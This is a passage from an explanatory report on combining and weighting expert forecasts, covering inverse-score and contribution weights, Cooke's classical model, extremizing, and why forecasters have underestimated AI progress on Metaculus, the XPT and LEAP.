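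Developers of forecasting bots tend to use both methods, and *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* lists combining forecasts and then recalibrating them among the adjustments worth making. A survey organiser would also want to do both, by correcting each respondent's forecasts and then combining them. Peng and colleagues did not test this, because they compared only individual corrected models with the pairs.

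## How are respondents weighted by their track record?

An organiser who doesn't trust personal corrections can leave every forecast as stated and weight it by the respondent's track record. Nearly all the evidence on whether this helps comes from geopolitical tournaments and economic surveys. Weighting has usually made the combined forecast more accurate in the tournaments, but it has often failed to beat a plain average in the economic surveys.

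### Weights from past scores

The simplest rule weights people in inverse proportion to their average squared error on past questions, which for probabilities is the Brier score. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces the rule to work by Bates and Granger in 1969. If person i has a past Brier score of Bᵢ and the panel has n members:

weight of person i = (1/Bᵢ) / (1/B₁ + 1/B₂ + … + 1/Bₙ)

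Suppose three people have past Brier scores of 0.12, 0.20 and 0.30. The inverses are 8.33, 5 and 3.33, so the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three now give a new event probabilities of 40, 20 and 10 percent. The weighted average of their log-odds is:

0.5 × (−0.41) + 0.3 × (−1.39) + 0.2 × (−2.20) = −1.06

This corresponds to a probability of 26 percent. With equal weights the average is −1.33, or 21 percent.

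If the event happens, the weighted forecast has a Brier score of 0.55 and the equally weighted one 0.63. Both are poor because all three people thought the event unlikely. If the event does not happen, weighting makes the score slightly worse, 0.07 instead of 0.04. Even if events like this one happen exactly 26 percent of the time, matching the weighted forecast, weighting improves the average score by only about 0.002.

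An analyst can make the weights more unequal by squaring the inverse scores, or base them on rank, so that the second-best person gets half the weight of the best and the third-best gets a third.

| Rule | Weights | Combined forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 21% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Inverse score | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 26% | 0.55 | 0.07 |
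| Inverse rank | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 27% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Inverse score, squared | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 30% | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Best person only | 1, 0, 0 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the superforecasters, used weights of this general kind. Pavel Atanasov, one of the researchers, says in Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* that the weights drew on each person's track record and behaviour, including how often they updated their forecasts.

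Himmelstein and colleagues tested weighting by itself in the later tournament described above. On 64 questions, weights based on the volunteers' unadjusted past accuracy cut the Brier score of the combined forecast from 0.271 to 0.251. Adjusting the records for timing and question difficulty brought it down to about 0.24, roughly 12 percent below the unweighted score. On the paid workers' 98 questions, every version of the weights lowered the score from 0.339 to about 0.324, less than 5 percent.

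Among the volunteers, weights based only on intelligence tests and similar measures did just as well as weights based on track records, with a score of 0.239. They helped the paid workers' forecast much less (0.331). An organiser could use such tests to weight new panellists, who have no track record yet.

### Contribution weights

A person's own score does not show how much the crowd would miss them. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead compare the crowd's score with and without each person:

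contribution of person j = average of (crowd's score with j − crowd's score without j), over the questions j answered

People with negative contributions get no weight. Everyone else gets a weight in proportion to their contribution.

Ruth, Omar and Li, the three invented forecasters of benchmark scores, show how this works. Their plain average had a mean squared error of 126 on the first four benchmarks. Without Ruth the error would have been 49, without Omar 219, and without Li 151. Ruth therefore gets no weight, Omar gets 0.79 and Li gets 0.21. On the fifth benchmark, where Omar said 70 and Li said 62, their weighted forecast is 68, compared with 61 for the plain average, 64 for weighting by past misses and 72 for recalibration.

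Contribution weighting favours people whose errors offset the crowd's. Omar gets most of the weight because he was the least pessimistic member of a pessimistic panel. Weighting this way can therefore remove part of a shared error without changing anyone's forecast. But someone who always agrees with the crowd has a contribution of zero, however accurate both are.

Budescu and Chen tested the method on 104 events from the ACE tournament, using forecasts from 420 volunteers who had each answered at least ten questions. They predicted each event with weights calculated from the other events. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 75, and one point equals 0.01 on the Brier scale.

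| Method | People counted | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 220 | 88.26 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 220 | 86.46 |
| Equal weights, everyone | 420 | 83.73 |
| Weights from past scores, top 220 | 220 | 80.07 |
| Weights from past scores, everyone | 420 | 77.35 |

More than half of the gain came from dropping people with negative contributions, and the rest from weighting those who remained. The method also beat equal weights on 71 of 90 later events, using weights calculated only from questions that had already resolved. The exception was economics, where it lowered the average score from 83.7 to 78.6 on 16 events.

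Some of the improvement may come from correcting bias rather than from finding knowledgeable people. Volunteers in this tournament tended to expect too much change, so anyone who habitually gave low probabilities would have improved the average and earned a positive contribution, even without knowing much about the events.

A larger test did not repeat the surprisingly poor result for weights based on past scores. In *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues compared the methods in eight groups of forecasters over two years. Past-score weights beat equal weights in seven of the eight, usually by about two points. Contribution weights did best in all eight. Their advantage over equal weights was about six points among people working alone in the first year but only half a point among teams in the second. Equal weights already scored about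 95 for those teams, which left little to gain. Everyone in this test had answered at least 20 questions, so longer records may explain why past scores worked better than in the earlier study.

### Cooke's classical model

A new panel can take years to build a track record. The classical model, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, uses a test instead. The people running the survey ask each expert seed questions, whose answers they know and the experts do not. Researchers have used the model to combine experts' judgments about volcanic eruptions and nuclear safety.

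Experts typically answer each seed question with a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If they are well calibrated, about 5 percent of the true values fall below the lowest figure, 45 percent in each of the two middle intervals, and 5 percent above the highest figure. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much through bad luck. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. An expert's weight is then:

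weight ∝ calibration score × information score, or 0 if the calibration score is below a cutoff

The analyst usually picks the cutoff that makes the combined forecast do best on the seed questions.

The calibration score falls steeply when too many true values land outside an expert's ranges. On ten seed questions, an expert with one true value below the range, one above it and the other eight split evenly between the middle intervals gets a calibration score of about 0.83. An expert with three below, three above and four in the middle gets about 0.002, and would need an information score more than 400 times higher than the first expert's to earn the same weight.

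Budescu and Chen cite two comparisons in which Cooke's weights generally beat both equal weights and the best single expert. They also repeat a warning that such weights can let a few people dominate, which is risky when the seed questions differ from the questions that matter.

This could easily happen in an AI survey. The answers to seed questions are already known, so the questions test what people know and how well they judge their own knowledge, but not whether they can foresee progress. In the geopolitical results above, overconfidence on a political quiz was only weakly related to forecasting accuracy. AI experts could also look up most published results, so the analyst would need to base the questions on unpublished ones.

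### Keeping only the best few

An organiser can also average only the forecasts of a few top performers. Budescu and Chen tested this on 90 economists who had predicted inflation over 13 years in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. They used the same scoring formula, but the economists spread their probability over seven ranges, so a person who gave every range the same chance would score about 57.

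| Inflation forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, everyone | 57.86 |
| Contribution weights, all positive contributors | 60.97 |
| Contribution weights, top six | 61.62 |
| Equal weights, top six | 62.57 |

With only six respondents left, the plain average did better than the weighted one. With fewer than three, both averages did worse than the average of all respondents. Six was the best number in hindsight, so an organiser who had to choose it in advance would probably have gained less.

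The same method did not significantly improve forecasts of economic growth. Even the weighted growth forecast scored below 57, so the forecasters had little knowledge for weighting to draw on. Forty-one percent of forecasters had a positive contribution on inflation or on growth but not on both. If forecasting two closely related economic indicators takes different experts, then forecasting AI benchmarks and AI's effects on employment may too.

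Following only the best forecaster can waste information that several people hold jointly. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two perfectly calibrated weather forecasters. For three equal parts of a period, the first gives a chance of rain of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and the second gives 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Both can be calibrated only if the actual rates of rain are 2/3, 0 and 2/3. It therefore never rains in the middle third, but no one could tell this from either forecaster alone. A plain average would also miss it, since it gives 1/3 for those days.

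### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have repeatedly found that a plain average of forecasts beats more sophisticated weighting, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits the name to Stock and Watson, who used it in 2004.

In theory, weighting respondents by track record should help, because the best possible weights cannot do worse than equal ones. Suppose Ana's forecasts typically miss by 10 points and Ben's by 12, and their errors are unrelated. With the best weights, 0.59 for Ana and 0.41 for Ben, their combined forecast typically misses by 7.7 points, compared with 7.8 for equal weights.

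The analyst also has to estimate those weights from past errors, and giving Ana a weight above 0.68 or below 0.50 would do worse than equal weights. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimated weight falls outside that range about 56 percent of the time when each record contains ten questions, and about a quarter of the time when each contains 38. Equal weights have no estimation error, although they are slightly wrong in this example.

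Accurate people may also share information. Suppose Cleo joins the panel, reads everything Ana reads and makes exactly the same errors. The best weights still give Ben 0.41, and Ana and Cleo together 0.59. Equal weights already give Ana and Cleo too much, 0.67, and weighting by past accuracy gives them 0.74. Their shared errors then count even more, and the combined forecast typically misses by 8.0 points, compared with 7.8 for equal weights.

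In principle the analyst can allow for this by estimating how everyone's errors are related. If Σ is the matrix of the variances and covariances of people's errors, and **1** is a column of ones, the best weights are:

w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)

For the 264 matched panellists in LEAP, Σ contains 34,980 different numbers, too many to estimate from two years of questions. According to *Forecast combinations*, methods that ignore the correlations between errors have usually outperformed methods that try to estimate them.

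*Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) compared many ways of combining the European survey's forecasts. Few beat the plain average for economic growth or unemployment, though the results for inflation were better. A few methods will look good by luck when many are tried, and after allowing for this, Genre and colleagues warned against assuming that the gains would last.

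Even a real improvement from weighting can be hard to detect. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that the standard tests can hardly distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, because the variation in the forecasts is much larger than the effect of changing the weights. Similarly, in *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network that learned to combine two standard statistical models beat their plain average in only 49 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the data.

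Weights have won when analysts restricted them. *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* reports good results from the European survey, even with many forecasters, when the weights had to be positive and add up to 1. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, beat the plain average and several other methods on an American survey of economists. In its simplest form, their method chooses the weights w that minimise:

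Σ wᵢ² (xᵢ − m)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a person's current forecast, m is the centre of the panel's forecasts and sᵢ is the weight based on the person's track record. The first term reduces the weight of people whose forecasts are far from the centre, and the second keeps each person's weight close to sᵢ. A larger λ gives the track record more influence.

That first term could do harm in AI surveys. Forecasts far from the centre are often mistakes, but when the whole panel is too cautious, the respondents furthest above the centre may be the most accurate. The method would still give them less weight.

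The tournaments probably had more to gain from weighting because their participants differed more. Volunteers and paid online workers range from careful forecasters to people who hardly try, while professional economists use similar data and methods. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that equal weights are the best fixed weights under certain conditions, including that everyone is equally accurate on average. It is unclear whether AI experts are more like the volunteers or the economists. A sudden change in the pace of AI progress would favour equal weights, since those who did best under the old trend may not do best under the new one.

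### Weighting and extremizing

Many tournament forecasts combine weighting with extremizing, which pushes an average away from 50 percent. In the log-odds function used for recalibration, this means applying a slope above 1 to the combined forecast. Weighting changes whose forecasts count most, while extremizing corrects for the caution that comes from averaging the forecasts of people who know different things.

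*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip that comes up heads. Each correctly puts the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. The right combined answer is also 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips, because they then have twice as much evidence.

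A weighted average always lies within the range of the original forecasts, so no weights could turn two forecasts of 2/3 into 4/5. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, shows that medians and other kinds of average have the same weakness. Extremizing does not, and in the coin example a slope of 2 gives exactly 4/5. But using that slope would be a mistake if both people had seen the same flip. Their forecasts would be the same whether they saw one flip or two different ones, so the analyst has to judge how much information people share.

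In the earlier example with forecasts of 40, 20 and 10 percent, weighting and extremizing move the combined forecast in opposite directions. The slope of 1.5 is only illustrative.

| Method | Combined forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 21% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Weighted | 26% | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Equal weights, extremized | 12% | 0.77 | 0.01 |
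| Weighted and extremized | 17% | 0.69 | 0.03 |

If the event doesn't happen, the forecast with both adjustments scores better than the plain average, even though weighting alone makes the score worse. Someone who compared only the fully adjusted forecast with the plain average might wrongly credit the weights for the improvement.

The Good Judgment Project's best-known comparison also combines track-record weights with other adjustments, so it doesn't show how much the weights contributed. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports on more than 2,400 people who forecast 261 geopolitical events, either by trading in a prediction market or by stating probabilities in a poll. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll. But forecasts from teams in the poll beat the market once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records,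 and recalibrated the result.

Himmelstein and colleagues' gains of roughly 5 to 12 percent are a better guide to the effect of weighting alone. Turner and colleagues gained 20 to 27 percent using a common correction without weights, but that correction also shifted the forecasts downward, and their questions were different, so the comparison is only rough.

Extremizing is riskier when the panel shares a large error. A slope of 1.5 would have turned the XPT experts' 8.6 percent chance of Olympiad gold into about 3 percent.

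### Uneven records and changing panels

People who pick easy questions can get too much weight unless the analyst compares them with others who answered the same questions, as Mellers and colleagues did. Himmelstein and colleagues used a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates good forecasters from bad ones. The method improved the combined forecast of the volunteers, who chose their own questions, but made almost no difference for the paid workers.

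Contribution weights include a comparison with the crowd, but they depend on the crowd's size. Removing one person from a group of 20 moves the average about ten times as much as removing the same person from a group of 200. Someone who answers questions that few others answer can therefore get a large contribution, positive or negative, from a few forecasts. LEAP largely avoids both problems because its panellists answer nearly all of the same questions.

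Weighting can make a panel's forecast less stable when people leave. Suppose the person with a weight of 0.5 drops out of the three-person example. The other two weights rise to 0.6 and 0.4, keeping the same ratio, and the combined forecast falls from 26 to 15 percent although neither person has changed their forecast. With equal weights, it would have fallen from 21 to 14 percent. One departure matters much less in a panel of hundreds, unless a few people hold most of the weight. When organisers report a change over time, they should calculate both figures from the people who answered on both dates.

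New members can reasonably start with the average weight, which the analyst can adjust as the questions they answered resolve. Su and colleagues' method can handle people with different histories because it needs only a summary of each person's past performance. Budescu and Chen recalculated contributions every year, which also helps with people whose accuracy changes. One of the economists in their study made large positive contributions at first and then got steadily worse.

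### Does a weighted forecast still represent expert opinion?

A survey meant to describe what AI researchers think should not count some of them ten times as much as others. Weighting by accuracy can also unintentionally change how much each profession counts. If LEAP's computer scientists did better than its economists on early benchmark questions, a weighted forecast of unemployment would mostly reflect the computer scientists' views.

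Organisers can publish both the equally weighted figure, labelled as the panel's opinion, and the weighted figure, labelled as a forecast. Bright Line Watch does something similar with its stated and corrected forecasts, and according to Satopää, the American survey of professional forecasters reports both a mean and a median.

Two figures also let organisers choose the one they prefer after seeing the results. Organisers can prevent this by announcing the weighting rule before the survey opens and reporting how concentrated the weights are. A common measure of concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give about 2.6, which means the forecast draws on the equivalent of 2.6 equally weighted people. In a panel of 339 experts, a value of 200 would mean the weighted forecast still draws on most of the panel, while a value of six would mean it mostly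 reflects the opinions of a small group.

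## Has using track records improved forecasts of AI capabilities?

Little of the evidence on track records comes from AI forecasts, and that evidence is mixed. On Metaculus, a combined forecast that gives more weight to users with good records has been more accurate than the plain median on yes-or-no questions about AI, but slightly less accurate on questions that ask for a number or a date. Superforecasters, whose records come mostly from geopolitics, have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks more than AI experts have. Nobody seems to have tested weighting AI experts by the accuracy of their earlier forecasts about AI.

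### The comparison on Metaculus

In 2023 Metaculus published two combined forecasts for each question. One was a median that gave recent forecasts more weight. The other gave more weight to users with better track records and then extremized the result. That year Metaculus compared the two on its resolved AI questions, and *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) made a similar comparison using scores from the site. Lower scores in the table are better.

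| Comparison | Questions | Plain median | Weighted and extremized | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: AI, yes or no | 64 | 0.207 | 0.182 | −12% |
| Metaculus: AI, numbers and dates | 88 | 0.096 | 0.103 | +7% |
| Grilo: AI, yes or no | 64 | 0.210 | 0.160 | −24% |
| Grilo: the same, a tenth of the way through each question's life | 64 | 0.226 | 0.182 | −19% |
| Grilo: all subjects, yes or no | 1,735 | 0.127 | 0.122 | −4% |

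The yes-or-no scores are Brier scores. For numbers and dates, Metaculus used a related measure, the continuous ranked probability score. It takes the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below a given cutoff, and averages the Brier score of that probability over every possible cutoff. A forecast spread evenly over the whole range would have scored 0.172, so both combined forecasts contained a good deal of information.

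On yes-or-no questions, the weighted forecast had a larger advantage for AI than for the site as a whole. Grilo illustrates this by noting that a forecaster would score 0.210 by giving 54 percent to everything that happened and 46 percent to everything that didn't, and 0.160 by giving 60 and 40 percent.

But the two analyses give different scores for the weighted forecast on AI questions, though their scores for the median are nearly the same, and it is unclear why. Much of the larger gain Grilo found comes from two sets of seven questions, which the site had labelled as AI milestones and an AI ambiguity series. The weighted forecast cut the average score from 0.219 to 0.091 on the milestones and from 0.203 to 0.051 on the ambiguity series. If no question was in both sets, these 14 questions produced about 60 percent of the total gain, and the score on the other 50 fell from about 0.21 to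 0.185, which is close to the improvement Metaculus found.

Neither analysis gives a margin of error for the difference between the two forecasts. Metaculus simulated how much luck affects the median's score alone, and found that even a perfectly calibrated forecast would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Luck matters less when two forecasts are compared on the same questions, but 64 questions is still a small sample.

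Metaculus says the weighted forecast did worse on numbers and dates because the median was already overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst, and extremizing made it more so. The weighted forecast fell further behind on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident misses more heavily, with 0.842 against 0.969 (higher is better). This matters for AI surveys because forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue and arrival dates are all forecasts of numbers or dates. If Metaculus's two main measures are roughly comparable, as it treats them, the weighted forecast improved the average score over all 152 AI questions by about 5 percent.

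Even that gain can't be credited to the weights alone. According to the model description Grilo quotes, Metaculus also calibrated each user, so the weighted forecast combined some form of personal recalibration with weighting and extremizing. Users also earned their weights from forecasts on all the subjects the site covers, so the comparison doesn't show whether a good record on AI questions, as opposed to a good record in general, identifies people who will forecast AI well.

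There seems to be no newer version of this comparison. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, also from 2023, scored only the weighted forecast, on 69 questions from a contest with prizes. That forecast did better than an even spread of probability on about 70 percent of the questions, but its average logarithmic score was 0.70, far below the 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. In an earlier round, organisers invited a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, who averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions. Selecting the participants may have helped, but the questions were different and may have been easier.

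The latest result on selecting forecasters comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which compared teams of forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, which is practically a tie, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below. Leaving out weak forecasters can matter a lot when a crowd contains many of them. But the questions were general rather than about AI capabilities, and 274 bots of very uneven quality are a poor model for a panel of invited experts.

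### Records earned in other fields

Relying mainly on superforecasters means weighting people by their record in another field, which has usually made forecasts of AI benchmarks worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a contest on benchmark scores that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers in the contest had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

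The 2022 XPT allows a broader comparison because its 38 resolved questions also covered climate technology and weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. If scores were normally distributed, an average member of the most accurate group would rank at about the 57th percentile of the least accurate group.

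The median's advantage over individual forecasts was about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Combining everyone's forecasts would therefore have helped an organiser much more than choosing the best group. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but no evidence that it beat a forecast based on the trend. Members of the public performed 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant, so some selection is worthwhile, though part of that gap may reflect effort rather than ability.

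The two groups differed more on AI than these averages suggest. On the four AI results described earlier, scoring each group's probabilities as a single forecast gives Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts (lower is better). An equal mix of the two scores 0.69, and giving the superforecasters all the weight because of their geopolitical record would have made that already bad forecast worse. Four closely related questions can't show that experts are better in general, but they do show that near-equal accuracy over 38 mixed questions is a poor guide to accuracy on AI.

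In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues tested whether people who had forecast more accurately on other subjects expected different things from AI. They calculated the rank correlation between past accuracy and each new AI forecast for members of the public whose earlier forecasts had been scored. All the correlations were weak, between −0.2 and 0.27. With a correlation of 0.27, keeping only the more accurate half of the respondents would move the average forecast by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

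Good forecasters among the public were also neither consistently optimistic nor pessimistic about AI. People with better records expected somewhat less from AI in drug discovery, driverless rides, electricity use and the Millennium Prize Problems, but somewhat more investment in AI and more use of AI for companionship. Most of the questions are still open, so this check compares people's predictions rather than their accuracy. The Millennium Prize question is an exception, since AI has solved one of the problems. Giving more weight to people with good records would have made the public's forecast on that question slightly worse.

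### When optimism looks like skill

Track records on AI questions should be more relevant than those from other fields. But when AI progresses faster than a panel expects, the respondents who predicted faster progress get the best scores, whether or not they understood why it would happen.

For each question, let d be the person's forecast minus the panel's average forecast, and let s be the outcome minus the panel's average forecast. The panel's squared error is then s² and the person's is (s − d)². Averaged over all questions, the person's lead over the panel (the panel's squared error minus the person's) has two parts:

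optimism part = 2 × mean(d) × mean(s) − mean(d)²

question-specific part = 2 × cov(d, s) − var(d)

The optimism part rewards someone whose forecasts are generally high when the panel's are generally too low, while the question-specific part rewards departing from the panel on the right questions. The covariance in the question-specific part, cov(d, s), is positive when the person's forecasts are highest, relative to the panel's, on the questions where progress most exceeds the panel's expectations. The variance, var(d), is a penalty for departing from the panel by different amounts on different questions, which helps only if the person knows where to do it.

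Omar was the most accurate of the three invented forecasters of benchmark scores. His forecasts were 2, 10, 11 and 5 points above the panel's average, and the outcomes were 10, 14, 8 and 12 points above it. His mean squared error was 34.5, against 126 for the panel's average, a lead of 91.5. The optimism part is 2 × 7 × 11 − 49 = 105. The covariance is zero, so the question-specific part is −13.5. Omar's whole lead came from being more optimistic than a panel that was too pessimistic. He showed no sign of knowing which benchmarks would move fastest.

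If the next four outcomes averaged 11 points below the panel's forecasts instead of above them, the same optimism would contribute −203, and Omar would go from much better than the panel to much worse without changing his forecasting habits.

Weighting carries this risk into the combined forecast. On the fifth benchmark, contribution weights moved the panel's forecast from 61 to 68 because they gave Omar most of the influence. This makes the forecast more accurate if the score ends up above about 64.5. For example, the weighted forecast misses by 4 points instead of 11 if the score is 72, but by 13 instead of 6 if progress stalls and the score is 55.

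More questions don't fully solve this, because a single change in the pace of AI can affect all of them. Suppose the surprises on any two of k questions have a correlation of ρ. For estimating how far off the panel typically is, those k questions are worth only this many unrelated ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between questions (ρ) is 0.5, forty questions provide about as much information as two independent ones. At ρ = 0.1 they provide about as much as eight, and no number of questions can provide more than ten would. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for AI questions. If it is high, all the fast progress since 2024 may provide little more than one independent observation of who was right about the pace.

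The problem is most extreme when an outcome is above every forecast, because ranking people by accuracy is then the same as ranking them by optimism. On a hard programming benchmark, AI reached the panel's median forecast for 2030 within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute then wrote that it looked forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters on such questions and seeing what else they believed. On that benchmark, the most accurate people will mostly be those who gave the highest numbers. Their other views may be worth knowing, but one question like this can't show that they have better judgment.

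Optimism improves a forecaster's rank much less when the whole panel is already optimistic. AI Digest's survey for 2025 had such a panel, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as the rest. Someone with the same views would probably have ranked near the top of LEAP on FrontierMath, because LEAP's median forecast was much lower. A forecaster's rank therefore depends on who else is on the panel, so an organiser can't simply apply it to a different panel.

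### Did the optimists have a better model?

Some people who expected fast progress would object that the pace was not luck. They gave reasons for it in advance, and many of those reasons held up. In March 2025, for example, Todd argued that four sources of improvement would keep working through 2028, and so far they have: training with more data and computing power, reinforcement learning, giving models longer to think, and better software for running them as agents. If optimists understood what was driving progress, they should also be among the first to notice when it weakens, and a survey organiser would be right to give their forecasts more weight.

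Some results from AI Digest's survey support this. The AI Futures Project, which helped to create the survey, reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Their lead over the other forecasters was largest on Cybench, where the panel's forecasts were too low, and on public concern about AI, where they were too high. Someone who gave high answers to everything would have done well on Cybench but badly on public concern.

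The same staff did worst, compared with other forecasters, on questions where their forecasts were too high. The highest-ranked of them did worst on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the other two did worst on the machine-learning benchmark RE-Bench. If ranks were pure luck, three unrelated people would all finish in the top tenth about once in a thousand tries. But these three work together and have similar views about AI, so their results are closer to one independent result than to three. They are also only the staff who agreed to have their names published beside their forecasts.

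Bold forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress, as the scenario *AI 2027* did for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's co-authors, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. The result depends on how they combine the predictions. In the original grading, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 percent, and the median prediction gave 84 percent.

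So a bolder forecaster would have been further off on most measures, though not on revenue. Todd notes that the scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Errors in both directions fit a real but imperfect model of AI progress better than they fit blanket optimism. But they don't rule out luck, because among hundreds of forecasters with different levels of optimism, some will always be close to the right level.

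The best way to tell the two explanations apart with the data that will exist soon is to calculate the question-specific part of each person's lead in one set of questions and check whether the same people do well in the next set. The questions should include many outcomes that a general optimist would get wrong, such as slow adoption or small effects on employment. If the leaders' advantage comes entirely from general optimism, as Omar's does, their records mainly show that the panel's forecasts were too low.

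A change in the pace of AI progress would more decisively separate forecasters with a better model from habitual optimists. Those with a better model should lower their forecasts before most of the panel does, when the causes of progress they rely on begin to weaken. Habitual optimists would keep forecasting high and lose their advantage in accuracy. It would also help if forecasters wrote down their reasons and said in advance what they expected to see first. For example, someone who expects fast progress because of reinforcement learning could forecast how much labs will spend on it and how much it will improve particular scores. Getting those steps right would be better evidence of understanding than an accurate final forecast.

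### Why strong forecasters have been too low

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer contest, according to de Neufville. Yet Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of the year. AI solved one in September, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90.

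*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) suggests one explanation, which is that good short-term forecasters learn to expect slower change than most people do. This habit works well for most questions that resolve within months, but it may work badly over many years, and long-range forecasters rarely get the feedback that would correct it. A track record built on ordinary questions would then reward a habit that causes errors in AI forecasts. This might also explain why machine forecasters make the same error, if developers tune them on the same kinds of questions.

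The length of the forecast can't fully explain these errors, though. The 5 percent forecast covered only about half a year, and LEAP's panellists made forecasts for some benchmarks that proved far too low within a few months. The habit seems to fail on AI even at the short horizons where it usually works.

Todd says he expected the faster trend to fade and gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up further. He also says his low forecast for a Millennium solution came partly from expecting a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. That was a reasonable view about how AI works, but it turned out to be wrong, and he could have held it without being cautious in general.

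Alexander notes that other experts don't accept that there is a problem, and there is a fair argument for their view. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5 percent chance should still happen one time in twenty, and people remember the spectacular ones. If each year's errors come from a single surprise about the pace of AI, there are only a few independent cases to judge by. Even if each year's surprise were equally likely to be high or low, five in a row would all go the same way one time in 16. Luck is a less convincing explanation, though, because the errors were large and continued after forecasters had seen the earlier ones.

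The right remedy depends on the explanation. If good general forecasters share a habit that fails on AI, choosing among them by their general records won't help, and an organiser should instead correct them as a group or rely on records from AI questions. If the errors were mostly bad luck, any correction will make the next forecasts too high.

### A fair test with LEAP's data

LEAP could settle much of this because the same people answer nearly all of its questions. An analyst would estimate every correction and weight from the early surveys, apply them unchanged to later surveys, and score the adjusted forecasts. Ideally, the later forecasts would be made after the early questions had resolved, since an organiser can't use outcomes that aren't known yet. An analyst could start sooner by splitting the 2025 and 2026 surveys, but both halves would then come from the same period of rapid progress,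 which would make any method that favours optimists look better than it is.

| Method | What the analyst estimates from early surveys | What its result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Nothing about the panel | Whether the survey adds anything to past data |
| Plain median | Nothing | The score to beat |
| Panel-wide correction | One shift and one slope for everyone | Whether the shared error lasts |
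| Individual corrections | A shift for each person, shrunk toward the panel's | Whether personal biases last |
| Track-record weights | A weight for each person | Whether accuracy lasts |
| Weights without the optimism part | A weight based only on the question-specific part | Whether people know where progress will be fastest |

If the weights beat the plain median but lose to the panel-wide correction, they have probably only raised the forecasts of a panel that was too low overall. If they beat both, including on questions where the panel was too high, individual track records contain useful information. A fair test would also combine the weights with the panel-wide correction.

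Trend extrapolation needs as much care as the other methods. An analyst who already knows the outcomes will choose whichever trend predicted them better, the slower one from before 2024 or the faster one after it. Analysts should therefore choose the period and scale in advance. For benchmark percentages, log-odds would be a sensible scale, because a straight line on it can't pass 100 percent.

LEAP's scores for probabilities, quantiles and single numbers have different units, so the analyst has to rescale them before averaging. Otherwise, a question about billions of dollars would outweigh one about percentages. The analyst should choose the scaling factors before the later outcomes are known. Questions that the panel settles by its own vote are best left out.

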